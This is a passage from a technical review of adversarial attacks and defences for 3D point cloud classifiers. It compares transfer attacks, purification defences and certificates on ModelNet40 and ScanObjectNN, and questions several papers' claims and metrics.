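A small network $\psi$ turns each feature into a vector, and $\phi$ sums these vectors, giving more weight to long-lived features. $\mathcal L_k$ contains the 50 longest lifetimes for pieces ($k=0$), loops ($k=1$) or hollows ($k=2$). With a plus sign, minimising $L_{dir}$ destroys features by shortening their lifetimes. After a short initial phase, the attack switches to a minus sign to create or strengthen features.

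After each gradient step, the attack removes the component of every shift along the surface normal, as SI-Adv does, and limits each point's total shift to 0.55, which is more than a quarter of the unit sphere's diameter.

*Topo-ADV* describes $L_{div}$ as pushing the topology away from the original, but the published loss has the wrong sign, because minimising a squared difference makes the two topologies more alike. The weight on topology is also tiny. In a cloud scaled to the unit sphere, no lifetime can exceed 1, so the 150 lifetimes in $L_{dir}$ change the loss by at most 0.15 in either direction, whereas the classification term adds 10 for every unit by which the true class's score leads.

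### Results on ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN

On ModelNet40, the attack succeeded on 99.86% of clouds against PointNet and 100% against DGCNN, taking about 8 seconds per cloud on a laptop. With the classification loss alone, success on PointNet was 99.19%, and adding the topology terms changed it to 99.09%, so they did not measurably improve the success rate. They might still affect distortion, but the paper reports only success rates for these versions with parts of the loss removed.

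Nor do the results establish that the topology terms changed the topology. *Topo-ADV* measures the change by persistence entropy, which describes how evenly the total lifetime is divided among features:

$$E_k=-\sum_i q_i\log q_i,\qquad q_i=\frac{d_i-b_i}{\sum_j(d_j-b_j)} .$$

It counts the topology as different if any of the three entropies changes, which almost any movement of the points would cause. On average, entropy rose by 0.06 for pieces and fell by 0.03 for loops and 1.49 for hollows. The drop for hollows is substantial, but small hollows between sampled points can disappear when points slide, even if the object keeps its shape. Measuring the entropy after an ordinary gradient attack would have shown whether the topology terms made a difference.

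The low distortion reported in the paper is also uncertain. On PointNet, the new attack scores 0.0121 for uneven spacing, compared with 0.2883 for HiT-ADV. The scores for HiT-ADV and the nine other attacks exactly match those in Lou and colleagues' paper, so they were probably copied from there, and only the new attack's score was calculated with the new paper's code. The ten older scores all lie between 0.288 and 0.381, although the attacks move points in very different ways. The new attack's score is 24 times lower than HiT-ADV's, which is more likely due to a different calculation than to much more even spacing. On a measure of curvature change, the new attack ranked third of eleven on PointNet but tenth on DGCNN.

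Other figures suggest visible outliers. On ModelNet40, the Hausdorff distance averaged 0.23 and the Chamfer distance, which the paper computes without squaring, was 0.0024. Most points therefore stayed very close to the original cloud, but the worst one ended up far from it. On a surface evenly covered by 1,024 points, every place is normally less than 0.23 from the nearest sample, so some points probably left the surface despite the tangent restriction. A spike 0.23 high would be about three quarters as tall as the 0.3 spike in the first section.

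On the hardest variant of ScanObjectNN, the attack succeeded on every cloud against both PointNet and DGCNN. The Chamfer distance was 0.0037 on PointNet and 0.0396 on DGCNN, more than ten times as large. This shows that the attack works on real scans, but the paper reports no other attack on this dataset for comparison. Topology is also harder to interpret here because parts of the objects are missing. A hole where the scan missed the back of a chair can create a loop that the chair doesn't have.

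### Imperceptible to whom

Wen and colleagues had tested GeoA³ on human observers. The parameter-plane paper, the lattice paper and *Topo-ADV* include no such test, and the main text of *Hide in Thicket* reports none. All four rely on distance measurements and on pictures chosen by the researchers.

The parameter-plane paper argues that people may not notice its changes because similar ones happen in real life, as when something presses down on a cap or a cloth covers a table. This argument is about plausibility, since someone could easily see that a cap has sagged and think nothing of it. That may be all an attacker needs, but distance from the original cloud doesn't measure plausibility.

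Lou and colleagues call their central assumption about human vision an intuition. Wang and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they concentrate changes at edges. The lattice attack instead penalizes changes more heavily in highly curved regions, because its cells are smaller there. Each attack does well on a distance measure that resembles its own penalty, HiT-ADV on the spread of curvature and the lattice attack on barycentric coordinates, so these scores can't show which approach is right. A direct test would deform smooth and complex parts of the same objects by equal amounts and ask people which objects had been altered.

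## Dense attacks on unseen and defended classifiers, 2020–2026

Most of the success rates so far come from attacks that used the victim model's gradients and faced no defence. In practice, the attacker may not have access to the model, and the model may clean each point cloud before classifying it. Since 2020, several dense attacks have targeted these harder conditions.

### Why white-box success rarely carries over

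Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective*, tested their own attack and older ones on ModelNet40. Xiang and colleagues' attack fooled PointNet every time, but the same clouds fooled DGCNN 1.4% of the time, PCT 4.9%, and PointMamba, a newer network that reads the points as a sequence, 1.3%.

Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the loss on the source network, which the attacker has, and $g_t$ the gradient on the unseen target. The attacker's best small step of length $\epsilon$ follows $g_s$. It raises the target's loss by only

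$$J_t(P+\Delta)-J_t(P)\approx\epsilon\,\|g_t\|_2\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. If the angle is 84 degrees, the step is a tenth as effective on the target as the best step would be. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, and two random directions in that many dimensions are almost perpendicular. A distortion penalty makes matters worse, because the optimiser removes any part of the shift that the source network doesn't need, including parts that might have fooled the target.

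### AdvPC

AdvPC, which Hamdi and colleagues published in 2020, uses an autoencoder $G$, a network that compresses a cloud into a short description and rebuilds it. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* that the attacked cloud has to fool the classifier both before and after the rebuilding. AOF's loss has the same two parts, with a low-pass filter in place of $G$. An autoencoder trained on ordinary objects tends to lose details that those objects don't have, such as fine noise fitted to one network's gradients, so the attacker has to find changes that survive compression. But the attack can also overfit to $G$, since it is a single network too.

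The table gives transfer rates from the 2026 comparison, in which attacks could change each coordinate by at most 0.18. The last two attacks are described below.

| Attack | PointNet to DGCNN | PointNet to PCT | PointNet to PointMamba | DGCNN to PointNet | DGCNN to PCT | DGCNN to PointMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 1.4% | 4.9% | 1.3% | 3.6% | 5.7% | 7.5% |
| AdvPC | 22.4% | 16.3% | 29.0% | 19.6% | 18.2% | 48.8% |
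| AOF | 29.4% | 25.7% | 36.5% | 20.7% | 29.7% | 63.3% |
| Medial-axis attack | 30.2% | 28.7% | 35.2% | 27.8% | 21.8% | 53.9% |
| Compact-subspace attack | 55.1% | 48.8% | 62.7% | 39.7% | 45.7% | 73.4% |

The choice of target classifier affects the success rate about as much as the choice of attack. For each of the last four attacks, adversarial clouds generated using DGCNN fooled PointMamba roughly two to three times as often as they fooled PointNet.

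### Cage-based deformation

Computer animators often bend a detailed shape by putting it in a coarse cage and moving the cage's corners. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* turns this into an attack. The cage starts as a sphere of triangles around the object. The method splits triangles where the points beneath them are dense or the surface is strongly curved, then fits the cage closely to the object over 2,000 steps. Each point becomes a weighted average of the corners $c_j$, and the attack moves the corners while keeping the weights fixed:

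$$p_i=\sum_j\lambda_{ij}c_j,\qquad p'_i=p_i+\sum_j\lambda_{ij}\,\Delta c_j,\qquad \lambda_{ij}\ge0,\quad \sum_j\lambda_{ij}=1 .$$

No point can move farther than the corner that moves most, and points with similar weights move together. This prevents isolated spikes without penalizing them.

Adversarial clouds generated against PointNet fooled DGCNN 68.6% of the time, PointNet++ 66.0%, Mamba3D 55.1%, PCT 43.8%, and PointMLP, a network built from simple fully connected layers, 20.5%. Clouds generated against DGCNN fooled PointNet 78.0% of the time, PointNet++ 84.5%, Mamba3D 53.1%, PCT 47.9%, and PointMLP 21.3%. The older parameter-plane attack had a higher average success rate with clouds generated against PointNet (58.9% versus 50.8%) and about the same rate with clouds generated against DGCNN.

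These rates aren't comparable with those in the table above. The cage attack has no hard limit on how far points can move, and even Xiang and colleagues' attack transferred from PointNet to DGCNN at a rate of 16.9% in the cage test, twelve times its rate in the other test. The cage test may also count clouds that DGCNN would have misclassified anyway.

The cage attack's main advantage is appearance. Ten participants looked at 100 objects and chose the most plausible of five attacked versions of each. They picked the cage attack 64.0% of the time, HiT-ADV 20.7% and the parameter-plane attack 9.3%. As in the study of GeoA³, this forced choice doesn't show whether participants would have noticed the attack.

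### Medial-axis deformation

The medial axis transform describes a shape by the largest balls that fit inside it. A pipe, for example, becomes a row of equal balls along its centre line. In Tang and colleagues' attack, an encoder turns the cloud into 128 balls, each with a centre, a radius and a list of learned features. A decoder puts eight points on each ball, for a total of 1,024, and a small network then adjusts their positions.

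The attacker changes the balls instead of the points. Enlarging a ball's radius swells a whole part of the object, and moving its centre shifts that part. At each step, the attack ignores the changes to a random share of the balls so that its success can't depend on a few of them.

In the 2026 comparison, this attack transferred about as well as AOF when the adversarial clouds were made on PointNet. When they were made on DGCNN, it transferred better than AOF to PointNet but worse to PCT and PointMamba. The balls may not explain all of the attack's success. The decoder rebuilds the cloud, so the output differs from the original even if the attacker changes nothing, and some of the errors on other networks may come from poor reconstruction.

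### The compact-subspace attack

The same problem is more serious for CoSA, the compact-subspace attack that Tang and colleagues published in January 2026. An encoder turns each cloud into 384 numbers, $z$. For each class, the attack groups the training objects' encodings into five clusters and takes the cluster centres as prototypes, the columns of a matrix $D_y$. It then approximates the object by a mixture of its class's prototypes, $z\approx D_y\alpha$, and perturbs the prototypes:

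$$z'=(D_y+U\Gamma)\,\alpha .$$

$U$ is a 384 × 3 matrix and $\Gamma$ is a 3 × 5 matrix. The attack optimises both over 2,000 steps to fool the source network, while penalising the Chamfer distance plus a tenth of the Hausdorff distance. It decodes $z'$ into a point cloud and clips the coordinates to the limit.

If the attack optimises $U$ afresh for each cloud, as the described procedure suggests, restricting it to three shared directions does not limit how it can shift a single cloud's encoding. The shift is $U(\Gamma\alpha)$, where $\Gamma\alpha$ is a list of three numbers, so the attack can produce any shift of the 384 numbers by pointing the first column of $U$ in the required direction. That would undermine Tang and colleagues' argument that the three directions force the attack to make changes that many networks respond to.

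In the paper's own tests, transfer from PointNet to DGCNN was 27.4% with neither the three directions nor the prototypes. Adding only the directions raised it to 32.2%, adding only the prototypes raised it to 52.3%, and adding both raised it to 55.1%. Nearly all the gain comes from replacing the object with a mixture of five prototypes, which changes its shape before any attack. Nobody can tell how much of the 55.1% is due to the attack without knowing how often DGCNN misclassifies the unattacked mixtures.

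Transfer also has a price. CoSA's Chamfer distance on PointNet was about 43 times that of Xiang and colleagues' attack, and close to AOF's.

### DUP-Net and IF-Defense

DUP-Net removes outliers, then uses PU-Net, a network that generates a denser cloud, to fill the gaps. IF-Defense uses a network that has learned an implicit function, which predicts whether any position in space is inside the object. The surface lies where the prediction changes from inside to outside. The defence then optimises the points' positions to fit this surface. This takes about 3 seconds per cloud, ten times as long as DUP-Net.

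*APC* gives PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 under untargeted attacks. The last column belongs to the paper's own defence, which is explained further on.

| Attack | No defence | Outlier removal | DUP-Net | IF-Defense | APC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 86.3% | 85.5% | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| Xiang and colleagues | 0.0% | 85.4% | 84.8% | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| PGD | 11.7% | 84.4% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 86.7% |
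| Tsai and colleagues | 4.7% | 65.3% | 75.3% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| GeoA³ | 0.0% | 65.8% | 76.2% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| SI-Adv | 0.0% | 72.7% | 79.6% | 82.0% | 85.0% |
| AdvPC | 0.0% | 44.7% | 69.3% | 79.2% | 81.5% |
| HiT-ADV | 0.9% | 16.7% | 31.1% | 83.6% | 85.9% |

Each of the defences stops the two oldest attacks, but they differ against HiT-ADV, which bends the object smoothly. This leaves few outliers to delete, but IF-Defense can pull the bent surface back towards shapes it has learned. Larger deformations are harder to undo. In the cage paper's tests on PointNet, IF-Defense cut the cage attack's success rate from 100% to 25.2%, despite the word "undefendable" in the paper's title, but the parameter-plane attack still succeeded 81.4% of the time. On PCT, the cage attack still succeeded 71.6% of the time.

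IF-Defense and DUP-Net can each lower a classifier's accuracy more than the attack does. IF-Defense lowered PointNet's accuracy on clean ScanObjectNN scans from 80.4% to 43.3%, probably because its surface network works poorly on incomplete objects. DUP-Net lowered DGCNN's accuracy on clean ModelNet40 clouds from 90.1% to 54.2%.

Errors that the defence itself causes count as successes for the attack, as in the tests by Tsai and colleagues. In the compact-subspace tests, Xiang and colleagues' clouds made on PointNet fooled an undefended DGCNN 1.4% of the time, but 11.5% of the time after outlier removal. CoSA's success rate on DGCNN stayed at 55% after outlier removal, but the defence probably stopped some of the attacks and caused new errors that offset them. On PointNet, whose gradients the attack could use, CoSA's success rate fell from 97.7% to 42.3% after outlier removal and to 37.1%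 with DUP-Net.

None of the attackers in the table optimised against DUP-Net or IF-Defense, so the IF-Defense results apply only to attackers who don't expect it. JGBA, which accounts for DUP-Net's outlier removal, cut PointNet's accuracy to about 20%.

### Spectral-wavelet purification

*PWAVEP* filters the cloud without training anything. Its argument is that attackers who want to stay unnoticed put their changes into high graph frequencies. An ordinary low-pass filter would remove these changes, but it would also smooth every sharp edge on the object, because each graph Fourier pattern covers the whole cloud. Graph wavelets are more local. For each scale $s$, a filter $q_s$ keeps one band of frequencies:

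$$\psi_s=U\,\mathrm{diag}\big(q_s(\lambda_1),\dots,q_s(\lambda_n)\big)\,U^{\top}P ,$$

and row $i$ of $\psi_s$ describes the detail of that size around point $i$.

The defence then scores how suspicious each point is. It computes how strongly the loss for the classifier's currently predicted label, right or wrong, depends on the point's high-frequency coefficients. It then adds $(d_i-\bar d)^2$, where $d_i$ is the point's average distance to its neighbours and $\bar d$ is the average over the cloud. Because the difference is squared, unusually crowded points score highly too. The defence deletes the highest-scoring 1% of points (about ten), sets the coefficients in the most influential band to zero for the next 9%, and rebuilds the cloud.

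These are the accuracies on ModelNet40. "Low-pass" is a simple graph Fourier filter that the paper includes for comparison.

| Attack | PointNet, no defence | PointNet, low-pass | PointNet, PWAVEP | DGCNN, no defence | DGCNN, low-pass | DGCNN, PWAVEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoA³ | 0.0% | 70.6% | 80.2% | 0.0% | 77.2% | 74.5% |
| SI-Adv | 0.0% | 68.4% | 75.5% | 0.2% | 75.7% | 74.5% |
| GSDA | 0.0% | 78.1% | 76.9% | 0.0% | 84.0% | 87.1% |
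| HiT-ADV | 5.3% | 60.1% | 66.5% | 1.3% | 63.2% | 77.0% |

Purification lowers accuracy on clean clouds by about one percentage point. The wavelets did better than the simple filter in five of the eight comparisons, most clearly on HiT-ADV, and slightly worse in the other three.

The attackers knew the classifier but not the defence. An attacker who knew both could get around the defence by using low frequencies, as AOF already does, but the paper doesn't test AOF. An attacker could also optimise through the filter, much as JGBA optimises through outlier removal.

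### Learned counter-perturbations

APC (Adversarial Point Counterattack) trains a small network to undo the attack. For each point of the attacked cloud $P'$, the network combines features of the nearby points with a summary of the whole object and outputs a correction $C_i$. The classifier, which stays unchanged, then receives $P'+C$. Training uses pairs of clean and attacked clouds and minimises the classification loss, the Chamfer distance from the corrected cloud to the clean one, and the difference between their features inside the classifier.

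A version trained on one attack did much worse on others, so the final version was trained on three: the attack of Tsai and colleagues, HiT-ADV and an attack that deletes points. Its results on GeoA³, SI-Adv and AdvPC in the table above are therefore for attacks absent from its training. It takes only 0.002 seconds per cloud.

Some of APC's gains come from removing outliers before the network makes its corrections. Against PGD, outlier removal alone reached 84.4% and the corrections added 2.3 percentage points, but against AdvPC the corrections added 36.8. APC beat IF-Defense by only two or three percentage points for most attacks on PointNet, though it is over a thousand times faster and still works on real scans.

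APC works on the point cloud, so it can protect classifiers other than the one used in training. For PointNet on ModelNet40, APC trained with PointNet++ or DGCNN gave an average accuracy of 77.2% across all eleven attacks, while IF-Defense gave 80.6%. This is an exception to the paper's claim that APC is consistently better than other defences at protecting classifiers it wasn't trained with.

The paper's untargeted white-box attacks used only the classifier's gradients. They would represent the upper bound of attack strength, as the paper says they do, only if they attacked the whole system. APC's network is differentiable, so an attacker who had it could compute gradients through the correction and the classifier together, with an approximation for outlier removal. The main paper reports no such attack. Some of the attacks it reports were also weak against undefended classifiers. Xiang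 and colleagues' attack left an undefended PointNet++ at 80.9% accuracy, so high accuracy after purification is weak evidence that the defense works against that attack.

### Manifold-aligned training

Alonso, Li and Li (2026), in *Beyond Defenses*, change how the classifier learns and leave the input alone. They suspect that networks overreact to changes that barely affect an object's surface. Their method, MAPR, gives the network 17 extra numbers per point, $\Phi(P)$, to describe the local surface. It also shows the network each cloud twice, the second time slightly rotated and jittered, and penalises

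$$\frac{\tfrac12\big[D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tilde\pi)+D_{KL}(\tilde\pi\,\|\,\pi)\big]}{\|\Phi(P)-\Phi(\tilde P)\|_F^2+\epsilon}.$$

The numerator measures the difference between the predicted class probabilities $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ for the two versions. Dividing by the change in $\Phi$ makes the penalty largest when the prediction changes a lot but the surface changes little.

Of the 17 extra numbers, twelve are the point's coordinates averaged over wider and wider neighbourhoods, and one estimates curvature. The other four are meant to track point density by repeatedly averaging a list of ones. But the weights at each point add up to 1, so these four numbers equal 1 at every point and carry no information about density.

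The table shows accuracy on ModelNet40 under PGD with a limit on the change to each coordinate and under a transfer attack that averages the gradients of several other networks.

| Victim model | PGD, ordinary training | PGD, MAPR | Transfer attack, ordinary training | Transfer attack, MAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 11.4% | 32.8% | 2.4% | 23.1% |
| PointNet++ | 11.6% | 61.8% | 9.3% | 47.5% |
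| DGCNN | 7.5% | 50.2% | 39.2% | 47.2% |
| PointMLP | 10.8% | 55.8% | 21.6% | 50.9% |

MAPR's gains are large, but they mostly disappear on ScanObjectNN, where PGD left PointNet with 6.0% accuracy and DGCNN with 7.2%. MAPR also beat adversarial training on most networks, but that training used mild attacks, with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.05. If the limit covers the whole cloud of 2,048 points, a typical point can move by only about 0.001.

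Here PGD attacks the trained network itself, but it needs the right gradients. The extra numbers depend on the coordinates, so the gradients must account for that dependence, and the paper doesn't report whether they did. On DGCNN and PointMLP, PGD was far stronger than the transfer attack with ordinary training, as expected of an attack with access to the network, but weaker with MAPR. This reversal is a reason to worry because misleading gradients would produce it, although different limits for the two attacks, which the paper doesn't state, could explain part of it. However, the extra numbers barely improved accuracy without the consistency penalty, so they can't be obscuring the gradients by themselves.

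### What a certificate guarantees

These empirical results each give the accuracy under a particular attack, and a better attack could lower it. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the prediction for a given cloud. The accuracy under the worst possible attack within that limit therefore lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best attack tried so far.

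*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, proposes FreqCert, a certificate of L2-norm robustness. FreqCert computes the 128 lowest graph frequencies and finds which of them each point contributes to most. It then divides the frequencies into 32 overlapping bands and samples 128 points for each band, preferring points whose main frequency is near the band's centre. One classifier labels each of the 32 smaller clouds, and FreqCert outputs the majority label.

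The theorem states that the majority label stays the same for every perturbation with

$$\|\Delta\|_2<R^{*}=\frac{\Delta\lambda\sqrt{K}}{8}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{p+1}g_{(i)}^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad p=\Big\lfloor\frac{15}{\kappa}\Big\rfloor .$$

The cut-off $K$ is 128, and $\Delta\lambda$ is the gap between neighbouring eigenvalues there. A point's margin measures how far its main frequency is from the centre of another band, and $g_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest margin. No point appears in more than $\kappa$ small clouds. The idea is that a perturbation below $R^*$ changes the main frequency of at most $p$ points, which affects at most 15 of the 32 votes.

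FreqCert's limit applies to the whole cloud, although the paper elsewhere defines robustness by how far each point may move, which is a much stronger requirement. FreqCert certified some ModelNet40 clouds up to a norm of 0.12, or less than 0.004 per point if all 1,024 points move equally far. Even the dense attacks with the smallest shifts, ITA and GSDA++, averaged 0.144 and 0.152 on PointNet, above the largest certified limit. Randomised smoothing, a standard certification method for images that works by classifying many noisy copies of the input, certified nothing beyond 0.02.

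The theorem as printed also needs unstated conditions, because its formula doesn't include the vote count. If all 32 small clouds agreed at the start, losing 15 votes leaves the majority intact, but if the vote was 17 to 15, losing two is enough to lose it.

The theorem also includes nothing about the classifier. A dense attack moves the points inside every small cloud, so the classifier receives different coordinates even if each small cloud keeps the same members. For instance, moving the whole object sideways leaves the graph and all the frequencies unchanged, but the theorem doesn't rule out a sensitive classifier changing all 32 votes. The certificate can hold only if the classifier's votes don't change when points move slightly, which is most of what a certificate against dense attacks has to prove.

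A companion theorem also contradicts this one. It states that no vote changes below a limit of $g_{(1)}\Delta\lambda/(4\sqrt K)$, which the paper calls tight. Setting $p=0$ in the main theorem also means that no vote changes, but the limit is then $K/2=64$ times as large.

FreqCert's empirical results don't depend on its proof. At an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.25, ten times the largest certified limit, FreqCert kept PointNet's accuracy at 78.9% under PGD and 69.4% under AdvPC. IF-Defense kept it at 74.1% and 69.3%, and DUP-Net at 74.8% and 68.9%, so the three were nearly equal against AdvPC. The paper doesn't say whether the attackers computed their gradients through the sampling and the vote.

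## How much distortion the standard dense attacks cause

Nearly every attack described so far succeeds almost every time when it has the gradients of an undefended classifier, so the attacks differ mainly in how much they change the cloud. In *Less Is More*, Tang and colleagues measured this distortion for five dense attacks to compare them with their own sparse attack, SCP. They tuned each attack to its highest success rate, which was 100% for all five, and then averaged the distortion.

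The table shows the results for PointNet on ModelNet40. The last two columns convert squared distances to lengths, assuming that the Hausdorff distance is squared. The typical gap is the square root of half the Chamfer distance, and the largest gap is the square root of the Hausdorff distance.

| Attack | Chamfer ($10^{-4}$) | Hausdorff ($10^{-2}$) | Earth mover's ($10^{-2}$) | Typical gap | Largest gap |
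|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 26.6 | 10.8 | 5.7 | 0.036 | 0.33 |
| IFGM | 9.0 | 9.9 | 1.5 | 0.021 | 0.31 |
| GeoA³ | 4.9 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.016 | 0.07 |
| AOF | 18.1 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.030 | 0.11 |
| SI-Adv | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.012 | 0.15 |

PGD and IFGM both leave spikes about as tall as the 0.3 spike in the first section. IFGM's Chamfer distance is a third of PGD's, mainly because the points it moves travel about half as far. It also leaves about a third of the points in place, while PGD moves nearly all of them.

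AOF has almost the same typical gap as PGD, but its largest gap is a third as long. It bends the object, so neighbouring points move together and few become outliers. Some of its Chamfer distance probably comes from its loss, which keeps moving the points until a wrong class leads by 30, whereas SI-Adv's loss stops as soon as the label is wrong.

GeoA³ keeps its farthest point much closer to the original cloud than any other attack does, because it penalises that point's distance. Its Chamfer distance is about half of IFGM's, but its earth mover's distance is higher. Many of its points evidently moved some way and ended up near another point's original position, which barely increases the Chamfer distance.

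Chamfer distance also understates how far PGD moves the points. PGD's $\ell_2$ norm of 2.80 means a root-mean-square shift of 0.088 per point, more than twice the typical gap of 0.036.

### Which rankings hold

The same attacks give a different picture on DGCNN and on the real scans of ScanObjectNN. Units are as before.

| Attack | Chamfer, DGCNN, ModelNet40 | Hausdorff, DGCNN, ModelNet40 | Chamfer, PointNet, ScanObjectNN | Hausdorff, PointNet, ScanObjectNN | Chamfer, DGCNN, ScanObjectNN | Hausdorff, DGCNN, ScanObjectNN |
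|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.5 | 8.8 | 20.1 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 1.0 |
| IFGM | 10.7 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| GeoA³ | 13.0 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 9.3 | 0.9 |
| AOF | 25.2 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 0.03 | 8.0 | 0.4 |
| SI-Adv | 8.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

AOF's Hausdorff distance of 0.03 is probably a misprint for 0.3. At 0.03, the largest squared gap would be barely larger than the average one, and AOF's distance on the other three networks was between 0.26 and 0.38.

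Tang and colleagues also attacked the point transformer and Mamba3D, which makes eight combinations of network and dataset. PGD has the highest Chamfer distance in seven of them, and SI-Adv has the lowest in six. SI-Adv's two exceptions are both on the point transformer, where plain IFGM has about half the Chamfer distance of SI-Adv or less. The tranformer's gradients may point mostly off the surface, in which case SI-Adv would discard their most useful part, but Tang and colleagues didn't test this.

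GeoA³ has the lowest Hausdorff distance of the five attacks only for PointNet on ModelNet40. AOF has the lowest in the other seven combinations of model and dataset. On the transformer with ModelNet40, GeoA³'s Hausdorff distance is 0.033, nearly twice PGD's, even though GeoA³ penalises Hausdorff distance. The settings may explain these high values, because GeoA³'s distance on DGCNN with ModelNet40 was 0.0055 and 0.0059 in two other tests, compared with 0.0206 here.

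IFGM's results on DGCNN conflict with those in Tang and colleagues' earlier lattice paper. Four scores, including the $\ell_2$ norm and the earth mover's distance, match to three decimal places, but the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances are 10.7 and 7.1 here and 15.8 and 12.4 there. One set of clouds can't produce both pairs of distances under the same formulas. With the older Chamfer distance, IFGM would rank behind GeoA³ on DGCNN instead of ahead of it.

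On all four networks, every attack had a lower Chamfer distance on ScanObjectNN than on ModelNet40. The classifiers make more mistakes on ScanObjectNN's scans, so many objects probably start closer to a wrong label. But PGD's Chamfer distance fell by a quarter to a third even though its $\ell_2$ norm hardly changed. Uneven sampling may explain this, since a moved point in a crowded region is more likely to land near another point. It may also explain part of the fall for the other attacks.

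### Larger steps for more sensitive points

Chen and colleagues argue that gradient attacks waste distortion by moving every point equally far at each step, although some points matter much more to the classifier. Their attack WAAttack, first posted in May 2025, gives each point a weight:

$$p'_i\leftarrow p'_i-\eta\,\omega_i\,u_i,\qquad \omega_i=\frac{\|g_i\|_2}{\|g\|_\infty}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient at point $i$, $u_i$ is a unit vector in the direction of the update, $\|g\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute entry in the whole cloud's gradient, and $\eta$ is the step size.

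Suppose 100 of 1,024 points have gradients of length 1 and the other 924 have gradients of length 0.1. If every point moves by $a$ along its gradient, the loss changes by about $192a$ and the $\ell_2$ norm of the step is $32a$. If each point instead moves in proportion to its gradient, the same change in loss takes a norm of only $18a$, which cuts the total squared movement to a third. The largest shift grows, because the 100 points with larger gradients now move by $1.76a$ instead of $a$. This fits the measurements on DGCNN, where the weights greatly reduced the Chamfer distance and $\ell_2$ norm but slightly raised the Hausdorff distance.

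The idea is older than the paper suggests. If $u_i$ is the point's gradient scaled to unit length, then $\omega_iu_i=g_i/\|g\|_\infty$, so the weight undoes the per-point normalisation. Liu, Yu and Su's 2019 whole-cloud rule is the same except that it divides by the $\ell_2$ norm.

WAAttack also adapts the step size to each object, based on how much a trial step reduces the loss. If the loss falls by more than 4% of its starting value, the step size stays the same. If the loss falls by less, the attack multiplies the step size by 1.6, and if the loss does not fall, by 0.8. The initial step size is 0.007, and the attack takes at most 50 steps.

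A second attack, SubAttack, divides the points at random into four subsets. At each iteration it tries a step on each of the 15 possible combinations of subsets, scores each by the fall in loss minus a small penalty for distortion, and keeps the best. Different subsets can move at different iterations, so the final perturbation may still be dense.

The choice of subsets probably helps most at the last step, when several combinations may be enough to change the label and the penalty favours the one that distorts the cloud least. Using eight subsets instead of four lowered the Chamfer distance on DGCNN further, from 2.10 to 1.69, but it requires 255 trials per iteration and raised the time per cloud from 2 to 14 seconds.

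Chen and colleagues compared their attacks with older ones on ModelNet40. Success rates were at least 99.7% in the tests shown here. Chamfer distances are in units of $10^{-4}$ and Hausdorff distances in units of $10^{-2}$.

| Attack | Chamfer, PointNet | Hausdorff, PointNet | $\ell_2$ norm, PointNet | Seconds, PointNet | Chamfer, DGCNN | Hausdorff, DGCNN | Seconds, DGCNN | Seconds, PCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
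| Xiang and colleagues | 4.60 | 3.75 | 0.77 | 93.6 | 22.96 | 2.87 | 74.7 | 1,729 |
| JGBA | 27.68 | 6.74 | 1.53 | 5.1 | 58.99 | 6.03 | 5.2 | 21 |
| GeoA³ | 6.55 | 0.56 | 1.36 | 97.2 | 10.60 | 0.59 | 83.7 | 1,768 |
| GSDA | 5.04 | 1.31 | 1.32 | 99.7 | 7.86 | 0.75 | 102.1 | 1,789 |
| SI-Adv | 3.72 | 2.57 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 14.91 | 1.96 | 0.8 | 10 |
| CIM | 3.81 | 2.51 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 14.89 | 2.21 | 1.2 | 10 |
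| HiT-ADV | 44.67 | 3.97 | 1.42 | 35.4 | 59.78 | 5.85 | 43.0 | 216 |
| WAAttack | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 3.20 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 5 |
| SubAttack | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 1.0 | 2.89 | 0.51 | 1.0 | 31 |

On PointNet, WAAttack's Chamfer distance is about a quarter of SI-Adv's. WAAttack uses no normals, distance penalty or surface model, so apparently much of the distortion in earlier attacks came from moving points unnecessarily. Most of the improvement comes from WAAttack, and SubAttack adds only about 10%.

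It is harder to tell how much of the gap to SI-Adv comes from uniform steps. The SI-Adv update published by Huang and colleagues divides by the norm of the whole cloud's gradient, which would make sensitive points move further. But 50 such steps of 0.007 could not produce an $\ell_2$ norm above 0.35, and SI-Adv averaged 0.56 in this test, so the code must normalise differently. The two attacks also differ in the directions they move points and in how they choose the step size.

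Although the new attacks caused less distortion, they still succeeded on most clouds after outlier removal on DGCNN. The success rate was 92.2% for WAAttack and 98.0% for SubAttack, compared with 96.4% for SI-Adv. These rates include errors caused by the defence itself.

The attack in *Adversarial Attacks on 3D Target Recognition Driven by Gradient Adaptive Adjustment* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also weights gradients, but by curvature. It reduces movement where the surface is sharply curved, and moves only about 28 points on PointNet.

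### Why a smooth deformation scores badly

HiT-ADV has the highest Chamfer distance in the table on both PointNet and DGCNN, even though it was designed to avoid visible outliers. Like the inflated sphere, it moves whole regions of the surface together, and most of that movement adds to the Chamfer distance.

On PointNet, HiT-ADV and GeoA³ have similar $\ell_2$ norms (1.42 and 1.36), so they move points about equally far on average. HiT-ADV's Chamfer distance is nearly seven times as large because it moves the surface itself, while GeoA³'s points mostly stay close to some original point.

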